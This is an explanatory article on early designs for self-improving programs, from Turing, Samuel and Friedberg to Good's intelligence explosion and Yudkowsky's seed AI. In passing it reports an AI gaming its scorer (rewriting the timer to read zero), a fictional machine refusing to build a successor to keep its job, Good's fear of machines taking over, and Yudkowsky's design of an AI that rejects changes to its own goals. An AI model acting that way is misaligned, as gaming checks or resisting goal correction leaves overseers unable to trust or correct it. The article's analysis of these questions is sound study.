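# Early theoretical designs for self-improving programs

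## What it means for a program to improve itself

A self-improving program changes itself in ways that make it better at its goal. In a February 1947 lecture, included in *The Essential Turing* (2004), the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions. This was more than a year before the first electronic stored-program computer ran. After a while the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", yet the machine might still be producing the results its builders wanted, only much more efficiently. Turing compared it to a pupil who learns a lot from a master and then adds more by his own work. He also remarked that letting a machine alter its instructions "does not get us very far". The machine still needs a way to choose which changes to make.

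Self-modification is any change that a program makes to its own code, parameters or rules. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they copy themselves to escape detection, but Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that their underlying algorithm stays the same. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the program better at its goal. It is recursive when the improved part also produces later improvements.

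### Programs as data

Turing had worked out in 1936 why a program can change a program. He described an abstract machine with an endless tape of squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time and follows a table of instructions. One of his examples prints 0 and 1 alternately, with a blank square between digits. The first line of its table means that in state *a*, facing a blank square, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state *b*. Turing encoded such tables as strings of letters, and this line becomes DADDCRDAA. He then designed a universal machine that takes any such string on its own tape and does whatever the described machine would do. It finds the line that matches the current state and symbol, carries it out, records the new situation on the tape and looks for the next line.

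Since the table is now text, anything that can edit text can edit it. Inserting one more C, to make DADDCCRDAA, makes the machine print 1 where it used to print 0, so its output becomes an unbroken run of 1s. Turing also had a rule for turning the letters into digits, which turns the original line into the number 313325311. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* stresses that the universal machine handles a program and the program's output in the same way, as sequences of letters to copy, mark, compare and erase. The universal machine's own table is not on the tape, and its builder sets it permanently.

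In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report to the US Army, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann observed that one memory can hold both instructions and data if the instructions are stored as numbers. They wanted the machine to use this by letting a program change its own instructions. For example, a program may need to look up a value in a long table, at a location that depends on an earlier calculation. The program computes the location and writes it into the instruction that fetches the value, so the same few instructions can handle data anywhere in memory. A program that modifies itself in this way does not become better at anything.

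### Three kinds of change

Sorting is a convenient example with some history. According to Knuth (1970), in *Von Neumann's First Computer Program*, a sorting routine that von Neumann wrote in 1945 is probably the oldest surviving program for a stored-program computer.

A program that sorts lists by quicksort picks one item, moves everything smaller to its left and everything larger to its right, and then sorts each part the same way. Quicksort is fast on long lists, but on very short ones it does worse than insertion sort, which puts each item into its place among those already in order. Programmers therefore set a cutoff and use insertion sort for pieces at or below that length. By the formulas in *Implementing Quicksort Programs* (Sedgewick, 1978), a good cutoff saves about 12 percent of the running time on a list of 10,000 items.

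The program can find the cutoff itself with a tuning rule that times every value from 1 to 100 on a sample list and keeps the fastest. On the machine that Sedgewick analysed, the fastest value would be 9. This is learning within a fixed procedure, because the program changes the cutoff but not the tuning rule that the programmer wrote.

*EvoSort* (Raj and Deb, 2025) tunes a similar cutoff in real software, along with the choice between two sorting methods, using a genetic algorithm. This kind of search recombines and randomly alters a population of candidate settings and keeps the best. *EvoSort* runs 30 candidates through ten rounds and scores each by the time it takes to sort a sample. Its sorting speed ranged from over 225 times that of standard Python routines to a fifth of it. The genetic algorithm itself stays the same no matter how many jobs it tunes.

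The next kind of change replaces the tuning rule, which is the program's learning procedure. Suppose a new rule times only cutoffs that are multiples of five, so it needs 20 trials instead of 100. It will probably choose 10 where the old rule chose 9. Sedgewick found that any cutoff from 6 to 15 does about as well as the best, so the sorting gets no faster. But tuning now takes a fifth as much work, so the program can retune whenever the data or the hardware changes.

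A routine, here called the chooser, made that swap. It has a list of tuning rules, tries each one on ten old sorting jobs, and adopts the rule with the lowest total time for tuning and sorting. The chooser is also text in memory, so the program can replace it too. Doing so changes the procedure that changes the learning procedure. A new chooser might drop a rule as soon as it falls clearly behind and use the time saved to try new rules, which it makes by editing the best one so far. The program can then find tuning rules that no programmer put on the list.

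Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey about robots, put most of this into two short formulas. Write *x* for what the system has learned, φ for the process that improves it, and *D* for the experience available:

- new *x* = U(φ, *x*, *D*)
- new φ = R(φ, *x*, *D*)

In the example, *x* is the cutoff, φ is the tuning rule and R is the chooser. If φ never changes, the system only learns within a fixed procedure. If φ does change, the new φ goes back into the top formula and determines what the system learns from then on. Neither formula changes R. Another formula could change R using a further operation S, but then S is fixed, and adding an operation above S only moves the problem up a level. Because a finite stack of routines has a top, the top routine must either stay as it is or work on its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that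 programs that work on their own text exist.

Writers disagree about when self-improvement counts as "recursive". Han and colleagues require only that the system revise its improvement process and keep using the revised version, even if whatever wrote the revision stays fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly requires that a change the system retains alter how it produces its next improvement. The new tuning rule meets this requirement, but the new cutoff does not. Yampolskiy requires much more. His system must keep getting better at improving itself, without running into diminishing returns. His example of a system that falls short is an optimizer, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and soon there is nothing left to gain. The faster optimizer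 still applies the same transformations as before.

The boundaries are also less clear in practice than in the formulas. If the tuning rule uses the program's own sort to rank its timings, a better cutoff speeds up the tuning a little. Han and colleagues therefore classify a component by its use, and one component can have two uses.

A better chooser is also harder to recognize than a better cutoff. Judging a cutoff takes one timing run. Judging a tuning rule requires letting it tune a cutoff and then checking the result, and judging a chooser requires waiting for the rules it picks to do their tuning. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore compares two procedures only when they have the same starting point and the same resources. Otherwise, a poor tuning rule that inherits a good cutoff would look like a good rule.

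### Four questions about any design

A design for a self-improving program specifies what the program may change in itself. The proposer is the part that suggests changes, and the acceptance rule is the test or proof requirement that determines whether the program keeps them. The fixed core is whatever the design does not allow the program to change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process in much the same way. It separates generating candidate changes, selecting one, and putting it into effect, and uses "mutable scope" for what the system can modify.

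For the sorting program the answers are these:

| What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff | The tuning rule | Shortest time on a sample list | Tuning rule, chooser, timer |
| The tuning rule as well | The chooser | Lowest total time on ten old jobs | Chooser, timer, the old jobs |
| The chooser as well | A further routine, or the chooser itself | Better tuning rules on jobs held back for the purpose | That further routine if there is one, timer, the held-back jobs |

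Every row includes the timer because, if the program could rewrite it, the quickest way to a perfect score would be to make it always read zero. Even with the timer left alone, a routine that returns its input unchanged would be faster than any routine that actually sorts. Raj and Deb guard against this by comparing EvoSort's final output with that of a standard sorting routine. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving program must always keep some part of itself unchanged, such as its goals or its checking code. In the sorting example, at least, it is hard to see how the scores could mean anything if the process being scored could also change the timer and the correctness check.

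### Scores and rates of growth

Judging whether a program has become better requires a measure. A utility function is a formal measure that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that better serve the program's goal. For the sorting program, it could be minus the number of seconds taken, with a million subtracted if the output is out of order.

Running time in seconds depends on the machine and the list, so computer scientists also compare methods by how their running time grows with the size of the problem. A method takes time O(*n*²), "order *n* squared", if for all large enough *n* its running time is at most some constant times *n*². Insertion sort's running time typically grows at this rate. Mergesort, which sorts two halves and merges them, takes O(*n* log *n*), which grows only slightly faster than *n*. In *Empirical comparison of sorting algorithms*, increasing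 the list from 10,000 items to 100,000 made insertion sort take about 93 times as long and mergesort about 12 times as long.

The notation drops constant factors, and Yampolskiy warns that these can reverse the order of two methods in practice. The cutoff exists for this reason, since insertion sort is faster on ten items despite its worse rate of growth. A method with the best possible rate of growth can still be useless on every problem anyone will ever pose if its constant factor is large enough.

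### Proof, and what a system cannot prove about itself

A timing run tests a routine on only a sample of inputs, so a routine that has sorted a million lists correctly may still fail on the next. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding from a program's text how it will behave. Some routines can still be proved to sort correctly every time, and an acceptance rule can require such a proof. The rule then depends on the proof system the program uses.

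A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every step of a proof. For example, a system might have the axioms *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + *y*′ = (*x* + *y*)′, where *x*′ means the number after *x*. Two steps give 0′ + 0′ = 0″, or 1 + 1 = 2.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a program that relied on an inconsistent system could justify any rewrite, including one that deletes the sorting routine.

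A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency, which requires only that the system never contradict itself. A system whose only axiom is "a cutoff of 500 is always fastest" may be consistent, but it is unsound because the axiom is false.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of such systems. The second of them matters most for a program that has to trust its own proofs. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, it runs roughly as follows:

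By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

A system of arithmetic can express a claim about its own consistency because a derivation is a string of symbols, and a string can be coded as a number, just as Turing coded his line of instructions as 313325311. "No derivation in F ends in 0 = 1" is then a statement about numbers. The theorem requires only a modest amount of arithmetic, which a system meant for general reasoning about programs will normally contain.

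The theorem gives no reason to doubt that F is consistent, and a stronger system can prove that it is. The proof is trivial if the stronger system is F with "F is consistent" added as an axiom. But the stronger system, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency either. If F did prove its own consistency, that would show that F is inconsistent.

Suppose a program accepts a new version of itself only after proving in F that the new version will make no mistakes, and that the new version will also act on proofs in F. The natural argument is that the new version acts only on what F proves, and that whatever F proves is true. But the second claim implies that F is consistent, so F cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, F cannot even prove of a single statement that it is true if F proves it, unless F already proves the statement. F can still prove facts about many particular changes, such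 as that the tuning rule with 20 trials runs fewer trials than the one with 100.

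## Learning programs of the 1950s and 1960s

The first learning programs proved nothing about the changes they made to themselves. They tried a change, and the result decided whether it stayed.

### Turing's unorganised machines and child machine

Turing (1948) described what he called unorganised machines in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was first printed in 1968. The builder connects the parts of such a machine largely at random, and training then gives it a function. The simplest kind is a network of identical units, each of which takes input from two others and outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. Turing suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an unorganised machine.

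Another of Turing's designs has an instruction table like those of his 1936 machines, except that many entries are incomplete. When the machine reaches a gap, it fills the gap at random, marks the entry as provisional and acts on it. A teacher can send two signals. "Pain" erases every provisional entry, and "pleasure" makes them all permanent. Turing managed to train such a machine, on paper, into a universal machine, though he conceded that his method was not much like teaching a child. The signals also can't single out individual guesses, so if the machine makes nine good guesses and then a bad one, the pain signal erases all ten.

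Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing a program that simulates an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make it easy to program. He guessed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child. Finding a good child program would also take trial and error. Turing compared this search to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. In this search, a person both proposes the changes to the child program and decides which to keep.

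Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical. A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it before. Such rules cannot change, which seems to leave no room for learning. Turing answered that the complete rules do stay the same, and that learning changes more limited rules, meant to hold only for a time. In the sorting example, the cutoff changes while the tuning rule stays as the programmer wrote it. Turing suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution without explaining it. Presumably he meant that ordinary laws change while the Constitution stays in place. But the Constitution also contains a procedure for amending itself, so the parallel fits a machine that revises its higher-level rules too, as long as something determines how it revises them.

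According to Muehlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, von Neumann doubted that learning from a teacher could produce artificial intelligence, and he concentrated on other problems, including machines that reproduce themselves.

### Samuel's checkers program

In 1955, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, finished a checkers program that learned from its games, and he showed it on television the following February. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explains why the program needs a way to judge unfinished games. Exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices per nanosecond. The program therefore looks a few moves ahead, usually at least three and at most 20, and scores the positions it reaches for how good they are for itself. It then works backward,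 assuming that it will pick the move with the highest score and its opponent will pick the move with the lowest.

The score comes from what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, which is mostly a weighted sum:

score = *P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Here *P* is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each *f* compares the two sides on one feature, such as mobility or control of the center, and each *w* is the weight of that feature.

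The program's simplest way of learning is to store positions from its games, along with the scores that looking ahead gave them. Suppose it always looks three moves ahead. If a position at the end of that search is already stored, its score reflects a further three moves, so the program is in effect looking six moves ahead. It can store the new score too, and a later game can use it to look nine moves ahead.

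Samuel's checkers program played aimlessly in some won games. With two kings against one, almost every line of play leads to a win, so a wasted move scored as well as a useful one. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a position's score slightly for each move the program had to look ahead to reach it. He also had the program discard positions it rarely used. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played very good openings and recognized most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a much better middle game would require at least 20 times as many positions.

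Samuel's other method adjusts the weights. After each move, the program compares the score it gave a position earlier with the score it now gets by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. Suppose the earlier score was 4 and the new one is 10. Delta is then 6, and the earlier score was too low. If mobility had added to that score and center control had subtracted from it, this is some evidence that mobility deserves more weight and center control less. The program keeps a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta. The feature with the strongest correlation gets the maximum weight, and the others get proportionately less. If a feature's correlation turns negative, the program reverses the sign of its weight.

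Samuel saw that this method was circular, because the program checked its scoring formula against scores from the same formula. He relied on the fact that the further ahead the program looked, the less the formula's quality mattered. In a footnote, he described a remaining loophole. A formula that merely counted the squares on the board would always give the same score, so delta, the difference between the scores being compared, would always be zero. Samuel prevented this by requiring the formula to include a piece-advantage term that the program could not alter.

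The program also replaces weak features. Samuel listed 38 features, not counting the piece advantage, and the program uses 16 at a time and keeps the other 22 in reserve. After every move, it marks the active feature with the lowest correlation. When a feature has eight marks, the program moves it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaces it with the feature at the top. Twenty-seven of the features were simple measurements, and the rest were logical combinations of these. Samuel found some features almost by accident, and he could not find a way to express some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use.

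The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula after its moves, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set the leading weight in Alpha's formula to zero, to move Alpha away from a formula that small changes could not improve.

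In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12 against Beta. It played extremely badly for the first seven games. By games 15 to 21, fairly good amateurs who tried the machine called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end its play was described as better than average. Yet Alpha won only two of the last seven games. Wins against Beta were a poor measure of strength because Beta kept inheriting Alpha's improvements.

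The learning was also erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel made several fixes, including smaller corrections when delta was positive, because bad play by the opponent had often led the program to adjust its weights wrongly. He also had the program bring in new features only a quarter as often. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, and the weights were much steadier. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during part of the second series.

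Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat its programmer at checkers. In 1962 a later version won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, which gave the program a better reputation than its general level of play justified. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes a greatly improved version with a better way to combine features, but reports that it still could not outplay checkers masters.

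### Friedberg's learning machine

Samuel's program could change only the numbers and features in one formula. In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student working at IBM, tried to make a machine that would write its own programs. He simulated a very simple computer, which he named Herman, on the same model of IBM machine that Samuel used. A "teacher" set Herman a problem and checked the answer, and a "learner" changed Herman's program.

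In Friedberg (1958), a learner tried many programs and counted the successes. Each program had 64 instructions, which were random at first. A typical problem was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and put the result in a given place. For each of the 64 instruction locations, the learner kept two candidate instructions, one in use and one in reserve. It credited the instructions in each successful program, and over time it favored the candidate with the better record at each location. It also occasionally introduced a new random instruction.

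Friedberg's machine solved some extremely simple problems. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field, that it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would. Discarding each failed program and drawing 64 new instructions at random would have been far faster. Friedberg said in The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* that he was not satisfied with how the machine had succeeded. He thought he was as close to his ultimate goals as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

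In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve an earlier learning machine by changing how it generated programs and credited individual instructions. They sometimes also gave it a few useful instructions to start with. With these changes, the machine performed only a little worse than chance. Versions without the scoring mechanism generally did worse, which they took as a sign that crediting individual instructions can help.

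Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had only made the search take larger steps, which made it more random and brought it closer to chance. He wanted to see at least some results that were better than chance before crediting the learning mechanism. That seems the right standard. Scoring may have helped this particular machine, but drawing programs at random would still produce a working one sooner.

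The clearest success in the 1959 paper came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty. Minsky pointed out that this demonstration did not involve assigning credit to instructions.

### Why small changes to code did not help

Minsky's explanation of how a learning procedure can do worse than chance starts with hill-climbing, which is making a small change, keeping it if the result is better, and repeating. This works when small changes usually have small effects. For example, slightly increasing the weight on mobility in Samuel's program changes its scores only slightly.

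A small change to a program usually makes either no difference to its performance or a large one. Changing an instruction that never runs has no effect, while changing the one that stores the answer can ruin the output. In Turing's example, one extra letter turned alternating digits into an unbroken run of 1s. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. A search that takes small steps therefore wanders among programs that perform the same, and learns almost nothing from each step.

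A learner that changes one instruction at a time can be slower than random guessing. Suppose one random program in 10,000 solves the problem. Drawing a new program each time will take about 10,000 tries on average. The learner mostly tests programs that behave like the last one. If a thousand of its tries are only as likely to succeed as one random draw, it will need about ten million tries.

Larger changes to a program avoid the problem that small changes often make no difference to its performance, but large random changes lose what the search has found so far. Genetic programming later exchanged whole pieces of code between programs, and language models can now propose changes based on code that people have written.

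### The credit assignment problem

Friedberg's machine had a second difficulty, which also affects learners that don't modify code. After a success, a learner has to work out which of its many decisions contributed to it, which Minsky called the credit assignment problem. If winning a chess game involves a million decisions, the learner could give each one a millionth of the credit. But this works only if the decisions contribute more or less independently, and Minsky thought that machines whose decisions did so were weak problem solvers.

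Instructions in a program often depend on one another. One that copies a bit to location 5 is useful only if another instruction reads location 5. Some instructions also earn credit they do not deserve. For example, a program that always answers 0 gets AND right for three of the four possible inputs. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, and Friedberg's learner had no way to recognize such groups.

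Minsky quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" contained enough information for a program to learn from in any reasonable time. Newell proposed setting subgoals and rewarding the program for reaching them. Samuel's delta got more information from each game because the program could learn something at each move. In his first series, each side made about 34 moves per game, and about 20 of these led to changes in the formula.

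Even so, Samuel found that the program sometimes credited positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the earlier positions where quieter moves had prepared it. The program had been ignoring any delta below a minimum size, so it learned nothing from the quiet moves. He let it keep comparing against the same earlier position until delta was large enough to count. This moved credit back toward the preparation, but sometimes too far, and Samuel knew of no precise way to assign it correctly.

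More broadly, Minsky advised giving a learner problems in order of difficulty and letting it reuse earlier solutions in later ones. Otherwise, he thought, a designer would have to build in advanced abilities from the start, or the learner would have to search on the scale of biological evolution.

### What the programs could not change

| Design | What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
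|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's machine with an incomplete table | Missing entries | Random choice | The teacher's pleasure or pain signal | Permanent entries and the effects of the signals |
| Samuel's checkers program | Stored positions, weights, choice of 16 features | Rules based on delta and low correlations | Agreement with delta; for Beta, wins by Alpha | The list of 38 features, piece advantage, look-ahead and learning rules |
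| Friedberg's machine | All 64 instructions | Random choice | Counts of success | The learner, the teacher and Herman's design |

Friedberg's machine had the most freedom to change its program but improved the least. Samuel's features gave his program a large head start but also limited what it could learn. It could choose 16 features from 38 in about 22 billion ways, and every combination used only ideas that Samuel had already written down. He wanted the program to generate its own features, though he knew of no satisfactory way to do it.

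Arthur Samuel deliberately prevented his checkers program from changing its own goal. If a programmer reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them.

None of these designs could change its own learning procedure, so none was capable of recursive self-improvement. When Samuel's first series went badly, Samuel himself found the faults in the learning rules and rewrote them.

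Minsky sketched a machine that would take over part of the teacher's job. An extra unit would learn which signals from the environment usually come with a reward, and would then issue its own rewards when those signals appeared. With good early training, the machine could eventually do without the teacher. Minsky warned that the machine's values might drift until they no longer served it well.

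## Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI

Samuel had to repair his checkers program's learning rules by hand. The British statistician I. J. Good and the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky each imagined a machine intelligent enough to repair its own, though neither built one. Good argued in the 1960s that such a machine would set off explosive growth in intelligence. Around 2000, Yudkowsky tried to work out what an AI would need to start improving itself.

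### Good's argument

Good worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he came to the subject through neural networks. In 1960 IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognize simple patterns. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gives the whole argument in a few lines:

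1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

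An ultraintelligent machine could plausibly design a better one, but Good's definition doesn't guarantee it. If people designed the first such machine, then a machine that far surpasses people at design should be able to improve on their work, including its own design. However, Good defined the machine as surpassing any one person, and thousands of people might have worked on it. It could be better than each engineer individually and still do worse than all of them working together.

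The explosion depends on a further assumption. People did not design the second machine, so it may be unable to improve on itself even if it is far better than people at designing machines. An endless series of improvements might also add up to little. Suppose the first machine scores 150 on some scale of ability, the second 175 and the third 187.5. If each gain is half the size of the last, no machine ever reaches 200, although every machine designs a better one.

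The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit in 2010. In his version, people will build human-level AI, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to AI far more intelligent still. He allows that "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system, could stop this progression. The last step relies on his "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and 25 such steps multiply intelligence by more than ten. Chalmers also requires a method of building AI that people or machines can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but does not meet this requirement,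 because getting better at it does not produce smarter children.

With the proportionality thesis, the argument works. The thesis may still be false, and Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the ways it could fail.

Good considered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

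### The rest of Good's paper

Most of Good's paper is about the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a familiar word or idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for up to half a second and suppress activity elsewhere in the cortex. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups. When an assembly breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly comes next.

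Good's example is the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of π. If Aitken's brain had just one assembly for each digit, the assembly for 6 could not determine the next digit by itself, because 6 is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part he knew, the last six digits always determine the next one; 415926, for example, is followed by 5. Each digit leaves behind subassemblies that die out at different times, so the ones still active also carry information about the order of the digits.

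Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel and perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. A connection that contributed to a success would have a small chance of strengthening by one step, and an unused connection would have a small chance of weakening. Good thought that most of the difficulty would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. If so, the machine could not help with the hardest part of the work, because it would not yet be intelligent enough to design computers.

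Good did not explain how the machine would improve its own design. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. The machine therefore proposes the new designs, but the paper includes no acceptance rule, meaning a way for the machine or its owners to check that a new design is better before they switch to it.

Good's economic case is partly playful. One estimate put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more. Good used this as a unit, suggesting that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, though he added that "the sign is uncertain". Simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars each. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, and even that might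 be hard to raise before the machine was built.

The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good answered, without giving a calculation, that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

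Many writers who quote Good stop before his requirement that the machine be docile. The requirement is somewhat circular, because people are supposed to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they can rely on the answer only if the machine is already docile enough to answer honestly.

Good's paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". Barrat obtained the note from Good's former assistant. Good thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He still accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but no longer hoped it would go well.

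### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He set out his design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and developed it further in a second paper. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. It would begin with a general but very weak intelligence and use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest.

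A seed AI would need more than access to its own source code to keep improving itself. An optimizing compiler rewrites code without representing what the code is for, and it soon runs out of improvements to make. Yudkowsky described several stages beyond this. At one, the AI recognizes that two pieces of code with different structures do the same job, so it can substitute one for the other. Later, it can connect an internal measurement, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, to the algorithm responsible, and try a new algorithm. At the last stage, it understands how its code produces its intelligence as a whole.

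The sorting program described earlier looks only for faster ways to sort. A program that also represented the purpose of sorting might detect that it uses only the smallest item on the list, and stop sorting.

Knowing the purpose of each part also distinguishes a seed AI from blind search. Yudkowsky gives the example of an eye that needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurs independently in 20 percent of a population, only one individual in 3,125 has a complete eye. Natural selection therefore cannot favor a part that is useless without the others until the others are common. Friedberg's learning machine had the same trouble with instructions that depend on one another. A designer can plan five changes that are useless separately and make them all at once.

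Yudkowsky was clear that a seed AI could not start from an unintelligent core, so somebody would have to build the intelligence first. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". In the mailing-list message *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort, with 10 percent for self-improvement and 10 percent for making the AI "Friendly", or good for people. Another message, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), lists getting the parts to work separately as the first milestone and getting them to produce a single thought choreographed by the programmers as the second.

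In the early stages, programmers would do nearly all the work and give the AI small parts of itself to improve, each with a clear measure of performance. Yudkowsky hoped it might become a strong programmer before its general ability matched a person's. He proposed giving it a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, and likened a human programmer without one to a blind painter. A program can also keep working on tedious details that people would not bother with, which is how compilers came to write most machine code.

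### How the goals were to survive

A program that can rewrite anything in itself can rewrite its goals. Samuel avoided this problem by making the piece advantage in his scoring formula unalterable. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argues that such protection would not last in a seed AI. If programmers added a rule that the sky is green, a young AI would believe it, but once it could examine its own beliefs, it would find the anomaly and correct it. A second rule to protect the first would need a third to protect it, and every gain in the AI's intelligence would threaten these protections.

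Yudkowsky's alternative was to have the AI judge a change to its goals like any other change, by predicting the results and evaluating them with its present goals. An AI that wants to help people will predict that a version of itself without that goal would help people less, so it will reject the change. The design therefore doesn't need a separate safeguard to stop the AI from editing its goals.

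Yudkowsky compared good design features to a fast sorting algorithm. If someone replaced the algorithm with a slower one, the AI would switch back when it noticed. If someone also deleted the AI's memory of the fast algorithm, the AI would eventually reinvent it, because the algorithm would still be useful. He wanted the AI to be able to recover every subgoal in this way from its main goals.

The programmers might get the main goals themselves wrong, and an AI that protects its present goals would protect the mistake too. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat what the programmers wrote as evidence about what its goals should be. It would take "minimize traffic accidents" to mean roughly that a programmer thinks minimizing traffic accidents is right, and it could revise the goal as it learned more. But the AI needs some way to decide what counts as a correction, and the programmers have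 to get that right too.

The argument also covers only deliberate changes to goals. An AI that wants to keep its goals can still damage them by accident if it wrongly predicts the effects of a rewrite. It would then use the damaged goals to judge the next rewrite. Yudkowsky recognized that errors in these decisions could be catastrophic and wanted the AI to spend far more computation on them than on other decisions. Whether an AI can prove that a successor will keep its goals is a problem for later formal work.

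### When gains fizzle and when they run away

Even with stable goals, a seed AI might improve itself a few times and stop. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes, where the size of the first domino matters less than whether each one knocks over the next. A simple model makes this precise. Count the first improvement as 1, and suppose that each improvement makes possible another that is *k* times as large. After *n* improvements the total gain is

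1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹

| *k* | Total after 10 improvements | Total after 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

Yampolskiy's optimizer gained 20 percent from its first pass over its own code and 3 percent from its second, so its *k* is 0.15. If that ratio held, all later passes together would add about half a percentage point.

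Even if each improvement is smaller than the last, the total gain can be large if the first gain was large. With *k* at 0.9, meaning each improvement is 0.9 times as large as the one before, the total is ten times the first gain. When *k* is above 1, the improvements keep growing, but progress may still be slow because the model doesn't include how long each one takes. If every improvement is 1.1 times as large as the last but takes twice as long, progress per year falls.

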